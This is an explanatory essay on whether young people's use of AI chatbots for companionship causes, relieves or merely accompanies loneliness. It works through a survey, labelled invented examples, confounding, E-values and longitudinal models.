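Without the survey's own figure, we can use invented numbers to show what a typical odds ratio would mean. Suppose that 1,000 of 3,000 young people use AI for company, that 30% of non-users are lonely, as before, and that the odds ratio is 1.5.

| | Lonely | Not lonely |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 391 | 609 |
| Non-users | 600 | 1,400 |

Six in ten people who use AI for company are not lonely. The odds ratio would have to exceed 2.3 before most users were lonely. Most lonely people in the table, 600 of 991, don't use AI for company. A school counsellor who looked for lonely students in this group by asking about chatbots would miss those 600 and pick out 609 who were not lonely.

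Learning that a student uses AI for company raises the student's chance of being lonely only a little, from about 33%, the rate among all 3,000 students, to 39%. In more than half of random pairs of one user and one non-user, both are lonely or neither is. In the remaining pairs, the user is the lonely one 60% of the time. If the odds ratio were 2, this would be 67%.

Loneliness also comes in degrees. If it follows a bell-shaped curve of the same width in both groups, an odds ratio of 1.5 means the two curves overlap by about nine-tenths, and a ratio of 2 means they still overlap by more than four-fifths.

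A gap this size can still matter across a population. In an analysis of its World Poll, an international survey, Gallup highlighted countries where people aged 50 and over were at least 10 points more likely than the youngest adults to have felt a lot of loneliness. China, where respondents answered on the web, had the largest gap in the other direction, with people aged 15 to 29 14 points more likely than older people to have felt a lot of loneliness the previous day. The 9-point gap in the invented example is not far below the generational gaps Gallup highlighted.

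If users had been lonely at the same rate as non-users, 300 of them would have been lonely instead of 391. Even if AI companionship caused the entire difference, it would account for 91 of the 991 lonely people in the table, or 9%.

The odds ratio does not show the direction of cause, because it is the same in both directions. The odds of using AI are 391 to 600 among lonely people and 609 to 1,400 among the rest, which again gives a ratio of 1.5. A headline saying that AI users have 50% higher odds of loneliness would report the same fact as one saying that lonely people have 50% higher odds of using AI, though many readers would draw opposite conclusions about cause.

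### Differences by country, sex, age and frequency of use

News accounts report AI use and ratings of AI companions by country, but they don't break down loneliness among users by country, gender, age, or how often someone talks to a chatbot for company.

Differences between countries would be hard to establish even with 15,925 respondents. If the panels behave like random samples, an odds ratio of 1.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 1.6 in the whole sample, but about 1.1 to 2.0 in one country with 1,000 respondents. Weighting would widen both intervals. One country's odds ratio would have to be about one and a half times another's before chance became an unlikely explanation. Sixteen countries also form 120 pairs, so about six pairs would differ that much by chance even if the true ratio were the same everywhere. Comparisons by sex would be much more precise, since each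 half of the sample would contain nearly 8,000 people.

A breakdown by frequency of use would be the most useful. Suppose three in ten users talk to a chatbot for company most days, and 60% of them are lonely. The other seven in ten do so only occasionally, and 30% of them are lonely, the same share as among non-users. Overall, 39% of users would be lonely, as in the earlier example. The odds ratio of 1.5 would then be wrong for nearly all users, since it would be 3.5 for the frequent users and 1 for the rest.

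## Four explanations of the association

An association between AI companionship and loneliness can arise in four ways. Lonely young people may turn to AI for company. Using AI for company may make them lonelier. It may make them less lonely, but still leave them lonelier than those who don't use it. Or something else in their lives may cause both the loneliness and the AI use. More than one of these can be true at once, even for the same person.

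### Lonely young people turn to AI

Lonely people have more reason than others to try something that resembles company. A chatbot is available at two in the morning and won't repeat a secret at school. That matters a good deal to a girl who expects other people to turn her down, though it may hardly matter to one who has three friends she can call.

Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that people who become lonelier seem "more inclined to turn to AI for companionship". *What happens when AI chatbots replace real human connection*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, says people use chatbots for relationships "because we're lonely". It cites a rise in the share of American adults with no close friends, from 3% in 1990 to 12% in 2021. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022,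 so it can't have caused that rise. But these national figures don't show that the people without friends are the ones who took up chatbots. In the Gallup survey, most people who had used AI for companionship had a close in-person friend. If loneliness led them to AI, most of them were lonely because they wanted more from the friends they had.

The survey's best evidence that loneliness leads young people to use screens is that six in ten often or always scroll when lonely. Gault quotes the researchers as saying that scrolling is a more common response than spending time with someone in person, and the two get nearly identical ratings for helpfulness.

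This makes it more plausible that lonely young people also turn to AI, because respondents described what they do once they are lonely, and they can use a chatbot on the same phone as their social media feeds.

Yet the result doesn't show that the same is true of AI. Scrolling takes little effort, while talking to a chatbot means putting something into words, and someone who has found a feed that helps may not look for anything else. If 60% of young people often scroll when lonely and only 33% have used AI for companionship, at least 27% often scroll when lonely but have not used AI for companionship. Habit may also explain much of the scrolling. In the same survey, 72% said they often watch short videos, whatever their mood. The two questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but someone who scrolls all day will also be scrolling when lonely. To show that loneliness itself makes a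 difference, researchers would need to find that the same people scroll more, or talk to a chatbot more, on their lonelier days.

The helpfulness ratings have a similar weakness. They come from people who chose each activity, presumably because it suited them, so they don't show that a teenager who usually calls a friend would find TikTok just as helpful.

### AI companionship makes people lonelier

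The most obvious way AI companionship might do harm is by taking time away from other people. Users of Character.ai, an app for talking to invented characters, spent an average of 93 minutes a day on it in 2024, or almost 11 hours a week, according to Brookings. If a third of that time would otherwise have gone to friends, a user would lose more than three and a half hours with them every week. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) argues for this mechanism, linking sustained AI companionship to lower wellbeing through less contact with people. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), a study of different kinds of AI companionship, draws on earlier research to suggest that the danger is greatest for heavy, emotionally dependent users who already lack support from other people.

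The harm from time spent with a chatbot depends on what that time replaces. An hour at midnight probably replaces sleep or videos rather than time with friends, most of whom are in bed. Gallup's 33% may well include people who have tried AI for company only two or three times, and they can't have lost much time to it. If lost time is the main problem, the association should be concentrated among heavy users.

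Zhao and colleagues argue more broadly that AI now does many things that people used to do for one another or together. For example, a student who asks a roommate to explain a chemistry problem may end up having dinner with them, a chance the student misses by asking ChatGPT instead. If they are right, asking AI for homework help can reduce time with other people as much as confiding in it does, and comparing companionship users with everyone else would miss part of the harm. But Zhao and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI makes its users more efficient, which could leave them more free time to spend with others.

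AI might also make people lonelier by changing what they expect from others. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in the 2011 book *Alone Together* that machines can give a feeling of companionship without the demands of friendship. Turkle's *Artificial Intimacy* is about what happens when people turn to AI for connection. A chatbot never needs cheering up and is never too busy to reply. After months of this, a boy may start to find his friends inattentive, although they treat him as they always have, and become lonelier because he now wants more from them.

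Expectations could also fall. If the boy stops wanting much from other people, he will feel less lonely, even as he sees less of his friends. His score on a loneliness survey would improve, though his parents might not think he was better off.

AI can make people lonelier even if lonely people also seek it out. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a loop in which loneliness may lead people to chatbots, which may in time deepen the loneliness. That article summarises Folk and Dunn (2026), *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a year-long study that found some evidence for each direction, though on different measures.

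A loop need not spiral out of control. Say a girl changes schools and becomes one point lonelier on some scale, that each extra point leads her to spend another half-hour a day with a chatbot, and that each extra half-hour makes her 0.2 points lonelier. The first half-hour adds 0.2 points, which lead to six more minutes a day, which add 0.04 points, and so on. The total approaches

1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 points

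The chatbot has made her loneliness a quarter worse, but most of it still comes from changing schools. Her loneliness would grow without limit only if each point of loneliness led to enough chatbot use to add at least one more.

### AI companionship relieves loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) makes the main scholarly case that these apps help. Many of the user reviews it examined suggested that the apps eased loneliness. Reviews are weak evidence, since people who gave up after a day may never write one, but the paper also reports experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger.

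*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) attributes the relief to "feeling heard". Being heard requires a response to what a person has just said, which a video can't give. The paper also mentions a study in which 3% of users of the companion app Replika said the app had helped keep them from suicide. Such reports can't show what would have happened without the app, but if even some are right, a few users benefit far more than an average would suggest.

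The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has also proposed AI companions as a remedy for loneliness in America. Meta has a commercial interest in whether people believe this, which is a good reason to prefer the researchers' evidence.

Defenders of AI companions usually compare using one with spending the evening alone, and critics with spending it among friends. Both can be right, since a chatbot could be better than nothing and much worse than a friend. The relevant comparison depends on what the user would otherwise have done.

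Talking to an AI could relieve loneliness and Gallup's finding could still hold, if users were lonelier than non-users to begin with. In the invented example below, 30% of non-users are lonely throughout. Among users, 45% were lonely before they first talked to an AI for company, and 39% are lonely now.

| | Lonely a year ago, before the users took up AI | Lonely at the time of the survey |
|---|---|---|
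| Non-users | 30% | 30% |
| Users, if AI relieves loneliness | 45% | 39% |
| Users, if AI makes people lonelier | 30% | 39% |
| Users, if AI makes no difference | 39% | 39% |

In the second row, AI companionship has helped 60 of every 1,000 users out of loneliness and the odds ratio has fallen from 1.9 to 1.5, but users are still 9 percentage points more likely to be lonely than non-users. A survey that questions everyone once provides only the data in the right-hand column, where all three groups of users look the same. The association could even grow as the chatbots improved, if more of the loneliest people heard about the improvement and tried them.

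The relief may also be brief. *Self-Expansion Through AI* refers to "state loneliness", which is how lonely someone feels at a given moment rather than how lonely they generally are. A conversation may ease loneliness for an evening without reducing it over the year. Scrolling may have a similar effect. Young people who scroll when lonely say it helps, but those who often watch short videos rate their lives lower overall.

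### Other circumstances produce both

Loneliness and AI companionship could go together even if neither affected the other. Gallup's researchers leave this possibility open, and Antipov reports that they also stress the importance of family, safety at home and money. A boy whose parents can't afford the football club or the bus into town sees less of his classmates and spends long evenings at home, where a chatbot is one of the few free things to do. A girl who can't safely invite anyone to her home is in a similar position. In both cases the chatbot may be a sign of the problem without adding to it, and taking it away would not address the cause.

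Heavy phone use is another possible explanation. The survey linked strong digital attachment to loneliness, as Век reports, and people who are always on their phones have more chances to try a chatbot.

Fear of embarrassment, which is hard to see in a survey, could keep teenagers at a distance from one another and also make them prefer to confide in a machine. In KQ2's *Young people turn to AI to be ‘their real, unfiltered selves’*, Alison Lee, a researcher at The Rithm Project, a nonprofit concerned with human connection in the age of AI, recalls a high-school student saying that nobody dances at prom any more because of Instagram. Anyone who dances will look silly at some point, the student explained, and someone will film it and post it for the whole school. Lee says the conversation helped explain why young people turn to the safety of AI.

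But the same story could be about lonely people turning to AI. If the fear makes a student lonely and the loneliness then leads them to a chatbot, loneliness is still a cause of AI use, and the fear only explains where the loneliness came from. To be a shared cause in the full sense, the fear must also lead to chatbot use by another route. For example, a popular student who isn't lonely might ask a chatbot a question that feels too embarrassing to ask a friend.

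### What Americans believe

In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, carried out from 22 to 28 June 2026, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for support with loneliness, and 19% said they do more to help. Another 14% said they do neither, and 27% were not sure (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*).

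Adults under 30 look more pessimistic mainly because fewer of them were unsure, 15% compared with 40% of people aged 65 and over. Among adults under 30, 49% chose "hurt" and 23% chose "help". Of those who chose one or the other, 68% said "hurt", almost the same as among adults of all ages and below the 74% among people aged 65 and over.

The public was more evenly divided on stress, with 29% saying chatbots hurt and 22% saying they help, perhaps because people under stress often need a plan as well as company. Asian adults, whom Pew surveyed only in English, were the only racial or ethnic group in which more people thought chatbots helped with loneliness (37%) than thought they hurt (25%).

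These answers are not evidence of chatbots' effects. A respondent who has noticed that their loneliest colleague talks to ChatGPT has seen the same association as Gallup and is no better able to tell what caused it. People may know more about their own experience, but Pew asked all respondents, including those who have never used a chatbot for company, about chatbot users in general.

### What each explanation predicts

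All four explanations predict the same result in a single survey, but they predict different results if researchers follow people over time, randomly assign who uses AI for company, or take AI away from people who already use it.

| Explanation | Following people over time | Assigning AI use by chance | Taking AI away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely people turn to AI | People who grow lonelier use AI more afterwards | No effect on loneliness | No change |
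| AI makes people lonelier | People who use AI more grow lonelier afterwards | More loneliness among those assigned to AI | Loneliness falls |
| AI relieves loneliness | New users grow less lonely than equally lonely non-users | Less loneliness among those assigned to AI | Loneliness rises |
| Other circumstances produce both | Both rise when circumstances worsen, and neither predicts the other among people in the same circumstances | No effect on loneliness | No change |

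Each row gives the prediction if that explanation alone is true. If loneliness and AI use form a loop, people who grow lonelier will use AI more and then grow lonelier still, and experiments will show that AI use causes harm.

Of the three methods, only following people over time can show lonely people taking up AI of their own accord. In an experiment that randomly assigns AI use, loneliness doesn't affect who uses it, so a finding of harm would leave open whether lonely people also seek AI out. To test that by experiment, researchers would have to change people's loneliness instead, perhaps by introducing some new students to one another and seeing whether they used chatbots less than the rest.

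The order of events can still mislead. People often try something new when they feel at their worst. A girl who first talks to a chatbot in the loneliest week of her year will probably feel better a month later whether or not it helped, so the table compares new users with non-users who were equally lonely. AI use can also seem to cause loneliness when it doesn't. A boy who senses that a friendship is ending may start talking to a chatbot weeks before he would call himself lonely, but the end of the friendship explains both his AI use and his loneliness.

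Experiments deal with these problems, but their results depend on what the comparison group does. Fortune (2026) describes a trial in which French adults assigned to personal conversations with chatbots became lonelier than people who went about their normal lives. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports a trial that compared a chatbot with texting another person, which is a harder test for the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared different kinds of chatbot conversation and found no significant effects. That result is consistent with either harm or relief, because a chatbot could help or hurt equally in every version.

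An average effect of zero can also hide effects on individual users. *Self-Expansion Through AI* notes that effects vary with age, patterns of use and attachment style (how secure a person tends to feel in close relationships). If a chatbot makes one user in five lonelier and another one in five less lonely by the same amount, an experiment will find no overall effect, just as it would if the chatbot affected no one.

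Testing what happens when AI is taken away comes closest to the choice a worried parent faces, but results from the first few days may be misleading. Someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year may miss it badly even if it has been keeping them from making friends. Their loneliness would then rise at first and fall only once they had found other company. If the harm came from changed expectations, improvement could take longer still, because a person may go on finding friends disappointing for months after deleting the app.

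Zhao and colleagues found that people became less lonely when they gave up AI assistants altogether, but most participants had used them mainly for practical tasks. To test the effect of companionship alone, researchers would have to let people keep using AI for tasks such as homework while blocking only the conversations they have for company.

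## Whether young people's circumstances explain both

A bad relationship with a parent could make a teenager lonely and make a chatbot more appealing. Kristine Gloria of the nonprofit Young Futures says that young people's relationship with AI "reflects the broader context of their lives", according to Education Week's *Artificial Intelligence Data* (2026). A circumstance can explain the association Gallup found only if it is associated with both loneliness and AI companionship, and if it leads young people to AI in some way other than by making them lonely. Statisticians call such a shared cause a confounder.

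Gallup's survey measured at least six candidates. News accounts connect only one of them, online-only friendship, to both.

| Circumstance | Link with loneliness | Link with AI companionship |
|---|---|---|
| Household finances | Not reported | Not reported |
| Safety at home | Not reported | Not reported |
| Relationship with a caregiver | Not reported | Not reported |
| Trusted adult outside the family | Not reported | Not reported |
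| Online-only friends | More loneliness among those who often talk online with them or with strangers | More AI companionship |
| Digital attachment | More loneliness | Not reported |

"Not reported" means that journalists mention no link, though the researchers may have found one. None of the accounts mentions adjusting the finding on AI and loneliness for any of the six circumstances.

### Money, safety and caregivers

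The survey's most striking result about home life concerns a different outcome, how respondents rated their lives. Those who had comfortable household finances, always felt safe at home and got on well with their main caregiver rated their lives 3.4 points higher on a 10-point scale than those in the opposite position on all three. The researchers adjusted this gap for other characteristics and for online habits. The question about finances measured whether respondents felt their household could cover its costs, not its income.

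These life evaluations measure how good respondents judge their lives to be overall, so the 3.4-point gap doesn't measure a difference in loneliness. A boy with loving parents and plenty of money may give his life 8 out of 10 and still feel that nobody at school understands him. The gap is also between two extremes, and most respondents probably fall between them. If the three circumstances contributed equally, each would account for a little over a point.

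Low income may not explain the link between AI companions and loneliness, because an American survey suggests that poorer young people are lonelier but less likely to use AI. In a study of 2,383 people aged 13 to 24, The Rithm Project found that 21% of those from low-income households felt lonely often or all the time, compared with 6% of those from high-income households. Yet the education news site The 74 reports that young people from low-income households were "three times less likely than others to engage with AI". If they are also less likely to use AI companions, they raise the rate of loneliness among non-users, and comparing users with non-users of similar income would show a stronger link. However, the American figure covers every kind of AI use, and the pattern may differ in Brazil or Poland.

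Weak parental support does seem to go with using AI for emotional problems. WCBM's *Youth and AI* reports that young people who had mental health concerns and used AI for them were 2.3 times more likely to name a lack of support from parents or caregivers as a barrier to care. YouthREX's *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* describes a survey in which young people with strong support from family, school and community tended to use AI "pragmatically". Both findings are about mental health more than companionship. A teenager whose parents won't take him to a therapist may ask ChatGPT about panic attacks without wanting it as a companion.

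### Trusted adults

In the Gallup survey, young people with a trusted adult outside the family, such as a coach, reported higher wellbeing than those without one. Those without one were also more likely to have none of the kinds of friendship in the report. People with no friends are often lonely, so lacking a trusted adult probably goes with loneliness too.

The link between having a trusted adult and using AI companionship is harder to guess. Gault quotes the researchers describing the friendless group as having "none of these friendship modes". If they counted AI companionship as one of the modes, nobody in that group used it. In this comparison, lacking a trusted adult would then go with less AI companionship, so it could not help explain why users are lonelier.

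### Online-only friends and digital attachment

Online-only friendship is the best-supported candidate for explaining both loneliness and AI companionship, but it would probably explain only a small part of a sizeable association between them. About 37% of respondents had an online-only friend. In a hypothetical case, 45% of these respondents use AI for companionship, compared with 26% of everyone else, which gives Gallup's overall figure of 33%. If 40% of them are lonely, compared with 27% of everyone else, and using AI has no effect on loneliness, then 34% of users and 31% of non-users would be lonely, an odds ratio of about 1.1.

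Online-only friendship may also be a result of loneliness. A lonely girl might look for company on a gaming server and from a chatbot in the same month. Gallup could check this with data it already has, by adjusting the odds ratio between loneliness and AI companionship for online-only friends. If loneliness led to each separately, the odds ratio would not change. If it fell, online-only friendship, or something that goes with it, would probably also be leading young people to AI companions.

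The digital attachment index combines time on a favourite platform, internet use in bed at night and feeling lost without a phone. People with higher scores were lonelier, and they probably also use AI more for company, since they are on their phones so much. But if the platform question allowed chatbot apps as an answer, AI companionship could itself raise the score. A girl who talks to a Character.ai character in bed for two hours every night would score highly on two of the three measures because of the chatbot. Adjusting for digital attachment would compare her with people equally attached to TikTok, and could hide any harm from the chatbot.

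### How weak support could produce the whole association

In the invented example below, half of 2,000 young people have weak support from the people around them. In that half, 50% use AI for companionship and 50% are lonely. In the other half, both figures are 20%. Within each half, users and non-users are equally lonely.

| | Weak support | Strong support | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who are lonely | 250 of 500 (50%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 290 of 700 (41%) |
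| Non-users who are lonely | 250 of 500 (50%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 410 of 1,300 (32%) |

Overall, 41% of users and 32% of non-users are lonely, an odds ratio of about 1.5, even though AI has no effect on anyone's loneliness. The gap arises because 500 of the 700 users come from the half with weak support, where loneliness is more common. Taking AI away from all 700 would not make anyone less lonely. If weak support causes the extra loneliness, giving everyone strong support would mean 300 fewer lonely people.

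The example works only because people with weak support are two and a half times as likely as those with strong support to use AI for company, and also two and a half times as likely to be lonely. If the rates of AI use and loneliness were each 40% for people with weak support and 30% for people with strong support, 36% of users and 35% of non-users would be lonely, a gap that could easily go undetected even in a survey of 15,925 people.

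### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Researchers can't adjust for something they never measured, but they can work out how strong it would have to be. In 2017, the statisticians Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced the E-value for this purpose. It starts from the risk ratio, RR, which here is the share of users who are lonely divided by the share of non-users who are lonely:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

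If 39% of users and 30% of non-users are lonely, the risk ratio is 1.3 and the E-value is

1.3 + √(1.3 × 0.3) = 1.92

A hidden circumstance could explain the whole gap if it were 1.92 times as common among users as among non-users and made people 1.92 times as likely to be lonely, but not if both figures were lower.

The formula comes from a limit on what a shared cause can do. Let *a* be how many times as common the circumstance is among users as among non-users, and *b* how many times as likely it makes people to be lonely. If AI has no effect, the risk ratio that the circumstance produces can't exceed

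(a × b) / (a + b − 1)

Setting *a* and *b* equal and solving for them gives the E-value. If one link is weaker, the other must be stronger, so when *a* is only 1.5, *b* has to be at least 3.25 to produce a risk ratio of 1.3. In the earlier example, 71% of users and 38% of non-users have weak support, which makes *a* about 1.86, and *b* is 2.5. These values limit the risk ratio to 1.38, and the actual ratio in the example is 1.31.

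News accounts don't give the share of users who are lonely, but the E-value can be calculated for a range of possible shares, assuming that 30% of non-users are lonely.

| Lonely among users | Risk ratio | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 1.07 | 1.33 |
| 39% | 1.3 | 1.92 |
| 45% | 1.5 | 2.37 |
| 60% | 2 | 3.41 |

Fairly modest differences in young people's lives could explain a 2-point gap, but only a very powerful shared cause could explain a 30-point gap. When loneliness is common, entering an odds ratio directly into the E-value calculation makes the association look harder to explain away than it is. For loneliness rates of 39% and 30%, using an odds ratio of 1.5 would give an E-value of 2.37, when the correct value is 1.92.

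A factor of 1.92 is large, but surveys have found larger differences in loneliness. Respondents with very high digital attachment were 2.1 times as likely to be markedly lonely as those with low attachment, and low-income Americans in The Rithm Project's survey were 3.5 times as likely to be lonely as high-income ones. Both figures, however, compare groups near opposite ends of a scale. A shared cause would also have to be linked to greater AI use, which rules out low income if poorer young people use AI less.

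### Causes the survey may have missed

Depression that began before someone first used AI for company could explain both their loneliness and their AI use. Gallup screened for symptoms of depression in July 2026, but those results don't show who was already depressed before turning to a chatbot. Some of the symptoms may result from loneliness or AI use, so adjusting for them could remove part of what the researchers want to measure.

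RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that young people who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months were more likely to use chatbots for mental health advice. This fits the idea that poor mental health leads people to AI, although some may have asked a chatbot first and seen the doctor later. Such use was also more common among females than males, and among those aged 18 to 21 than those aged 12 to 17. Age and gender could therefore also be shared causes of loneliness and chatbot use. They are the easiest to adjust for, because nearly every survey records them and a person's age can't be a result of either.

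A general anxiety questionnaire could easily miss social anxiety, the fear of being judged by others, because a boy who dreads the school canteen may be calm at home. Disability could also matter. A girl whose illness keeps her at home for weeks sees little of her classmates and has many hours to spend on her phone, and someone with a stammer may like typing to a chatbot whether or not they are lonely.

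A recent move to a new town could lead to both loneliness and AI use, but too few young people have just moved for this to explain much. Suppose 5% of them have, and that moving doubles both their chance of being lonely, from 30% to 60%, and their chance of using AI for company. Then 33% of users and 31% of non-users are lonely. Moving is more than three times as common among users as among non-users, so it easily passes the E-value of 1.92, but it produces only 2 points of the 9-point gap. A cause that passes the E-value could be strong enough to explain the gap, but a rare one usually isn't, though several rare causes together might be.

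Some causes of both loneliness and AI use may last only days. Alison Lee of The Rithm Project says that young people nearly always described a specific crisis that made them turn to AI. One girl asked a chatbot whether she was unlovable because nobody had invited her to her school's homecoming dance. Another had fallen out with her best friend and didn't want to tell anyone who might take sides. That quarrel could have made her lonely and also given her a separate reason to prefer a chatbot. Questions about household finances or safety at home would not detect it.

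### Feeling like a burden

The Rithm Project's study, *Youth, AI, and the Relationships That Shape Them* (March 2026), raises another possible cause, feeling like a burden to other people. In a survey, the researchers asked respondents how they used AI, whether they felt they belonged, and how much they felt like a burden because of their problems. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) describes the survey as nationally representative.

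Respondents fell into four groups. About 28% rarely or never used AI, 39% used it mainly as a practical tool, 18% used it for personal and relational support, and 15% engaged with AI characters in a more intimate, companion-like way. The last two groups total 33%, the same as Gallup's figure for AI companionship, but the match means little because the 18% includes people who asked for relationship advice.

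Kashyap Rajesh, a Cornell University student who consulted on the report, told The 74 that loneliness and the number of friends someone has "barely predict" dependent AI use. He said that feeling like a burden, feeling unable to be oneself and having no one to turn to do predict it. One 24-year-old man in the study went back to AI after realising that people "got tired of me complaining about the same thing".

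Hiding problems to spare friends could explain why someone with plenty of friends is both lonely and attached to a chatbot. He may feel that none of his friends really know him, and a chatbot won't get tired of listening. This explanation would also fit Gallup's finding that most users of AI companionship have a close in-person friend.

In *What we miss when we're missing relationship data*, Julia Freeland Fisher, who advised on the study, compares two types of people who use AI for emotional support. Most "social processors" said they always had someone to turn to in person. Only 7% of "private processors" said the same, and private processors were more than twice as likely as social processors to feel an urge to use AI more and more.

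But other results suggest that feeling like a burden doesn't usually lead to AI companionship. About half of the people who used AI only for information and tasks belonged to a type the researchers call the "Brave Face". This group was more than twice as likely to feel like a burden as the better-connected people who used AI the same way, yet they didn't confide in it. Young people from low-income households felt like a burden more often than those from high-income households (57% compared with 42%) and were less likely to use AI at all, though cost or poor internet access might explain that.

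The meaning of "barely predict" also matters, and The 74's article gives no statistic for it. Suppose half of young people feel like a burden, and that 50% of them are lonely and 20% depend on AI. Of the other half, 20% are lonely and 5% depend on AI. Within each half, lonely people are no more likely than others to depend on AI. Among all young people, however, 16% of the lonely and 11% of the others depend on AI, so loneliness does predict dependence. That link disappears only when researchers compare people who feel equally burdened. A model that also includes having "no one to turn to" would leave loneliness even less to predict, because the two are so similar.

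Even if loneliness is no longer a predictor in such a model, feeling like a burden may not be a shared cause. A lonely boy may start to believe that people avoid him because he is tiresome, and confide in a chatbot for that reason. Loneliness would then have led to his feeling like a burden, but the model could produce the same results.

Dependent use is also much narrower than Gallup's measure of AI companionship, which probably includes people who tried it only a few times. Young people might try a companion because they are bored, but be more likely to come to rely on it if they feel like a burden. Rajesh's claim could therefore be right about dependence without explaining why Gallup's users were lonelier than other respondents.

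The Rithm Project questioned its respondents only once, so its data can't show whether they felt like a burden before they began to rely on AI. Someone who has confided in a patient chatbot for a year may become more alert to signs of impatience in friends, and so start to feel like a burden. The Rithm Project's follow-up, *What Don't We Know?*, draws on conversations with 37 experts, including Michael Rich of the Digital Wellness Lab. It calls the earlier study a "snapshot" and lists which unmet needs lead young people to AI among the questions still to answer.

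## What studies that follow the same people over time show

A longitudinal study questions the same people more than once, so it can show whether loneliness tends to rise before AI use or after it. Researchers can't simply check which came first for each person, because many people are already lonely and already using a chatbot when the study begins. They usually fit a cross-lagged model instead, which consists of two equations:

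loneliness in May = a + b × (loneliness in January) + c × (AI use in January) + error

AI use in May = d + e × (AI use in January) + f × (loneliness in January) + error

Here b and e measure how stable people's loneliness and AI use are from January to May. The value of c shows whether people who used AI more in January are lonelier in May than others who were equally lonely in January. The value of f shows whether people who were lonelier in January use AI more in May than others who used it just as much in January.

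Suppose the researchers score loneliness from 0 to 10, count AI use in days per week, and find that c is 0.1. Two girls both score 4 in January, but one talks to a chatbot five days a week and the other never does. The model predicts that in May the first girl will be half a point lonelier than the second. If chatbots relieved loneliness, c would be negative.

### Comparing people with others and with themselves

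A cross-lagged model can show an effect where there is none, because one answer in January doesn't show how lonely someone usually is. In the invented example below, 1,000 isolated young people each have a 60% chance of being lonely at any survey and a 60% chance of using AI for company. For 1,000 well-connected young people, both chances are 20%. Using AI has no effect on loneliness in either group. The table covers only those who were not lonely in January.

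| | Isolated | Well connected | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users who are lonely in May | 144 of 240 (60%) | 32 of 160 (20%) | 176 of 400 (44%) |
| Non-users who are lonely in May | 96 of 160 (60%) | 128 of 640 (20%) | 224 of 800 (28%) |

Most of the users who were not lonely in January are isolated people who happened to feel better than usual that month. By May, many of them are as lonely as they usually are, which makes users seem much more likely than non-users to become lonely.

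To avoid this mistake, researchers can compare each person with their own average, which takes at least three surveys:

loneliness in May − usual loneliness = b × (loneliness in January − usual loneliness) + c × (AI use in January − usual AI use) + error

A model that compares people with their own averages can test whether they are lonelier than usual after using AI more than usual. Traits that stay the same, such as lifelong shyness, cancel out. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* applies a model of this kind to four surveys of 1,923 Dutch people aged 55 to 98. Using the internet socially predicted slightly less loneliness at the next survey, but loneliness didn't predict later internet use. In *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness*, Marttila, Koivula and colleagues also look at changes within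 individuals, using six surveys of 753 Finnish adults.

This method compares each person with himself over time, so it cannot show the effects of use that stays constant. For example, a boy who has talked to a chatbot every night for two years has no months of unusual use to compare with the rest.

### The 12-month study of adults

The most direct evidence on AI companionship comes from *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn's year-long study in *Psychological Science*. They surveyed adults four times, at four-month intervals. According to Hedrih, 2,149 people answered at least one survey. Half lived in the United Kingdom, 28% in the United States, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia, and their average age was 40.

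At each survey, participants reported how often over the past four months they had used chatbots for social purposes, including conversation, companionship and advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had done so at each survey, and the average frequency didn't change significantly over the year. Gault reports that Gallup asked about advice and companionship separately, so its 33% covers a narrower range of uses.

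Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways and got different results. One was a single question about how emotionally isolated from other people participants had felt over the same four months. The other was a broader measure of their overall sense of social connection, which tends to change more slowly.

| Measure | Did loneliness predict more chatbot use four months later? | Did chatbot use predict more loneliness four months later? |
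|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
| Lack of social connection | Yes | No significant link |

Neither the paper's abstract nor the news coverage gives the coefficients. In 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, Folk says that changes in chatbot use have "a small effect" on later emotional isolation, and that isolation has "a similarly sized effect" on later chatbot use.

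Psychologists usually express c and f in standard deviations, which measure how spread out people's scores are. In 2022, the psychologist Ulrich Orth and colleagues proposed treating 0.03 as a small cross-lagged effect, 0.07 as medium and 0.12 as large. These benchmarks are low because earlier loneliness predicts much of later loneliness.

Suppose that c is 0.03, that it reflects a real effect of AI, and that 30% of people are lonely. If everyone used AI one standard deviation more, about 31% would be lonely at the next survey. If they kept using it that much and b were 0.7, loneliness would eventually level off 0.03 / (1 − 0.7), or 0.1, standard deviations higher, and about 34% would be lonely. An effect that looks trivial over four months can therefore matter more over several years, but it would still explain only a modest gap between users and non-users.

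In the Association for Psychological Science article, Dunn explains the difference between the two measures by saying that chatbots wouldn't be expected to "reshape our whole self-image" and that their effects show up more in feelings of emotional isolation. That is plausible, but measurement error could produce the same pattern. One question captures a person's usual loneliness less reliably than a broader measure does, so adjusting for the earlier answer leaves more of the original difference between users and non-users. Some of that difference could then look like an effect of chatbots, as in the invented example. This would be less of a concern if Folk and Dunn compared people with their own averages, but the abstract and the news accounts don't specify the statistical model.

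It is also possible that chatbot use affects both measures equally. A result that is significant on only one measure doesn't show that the two effects differ, since the estimates may be close together on either side of the cut-off for significance.

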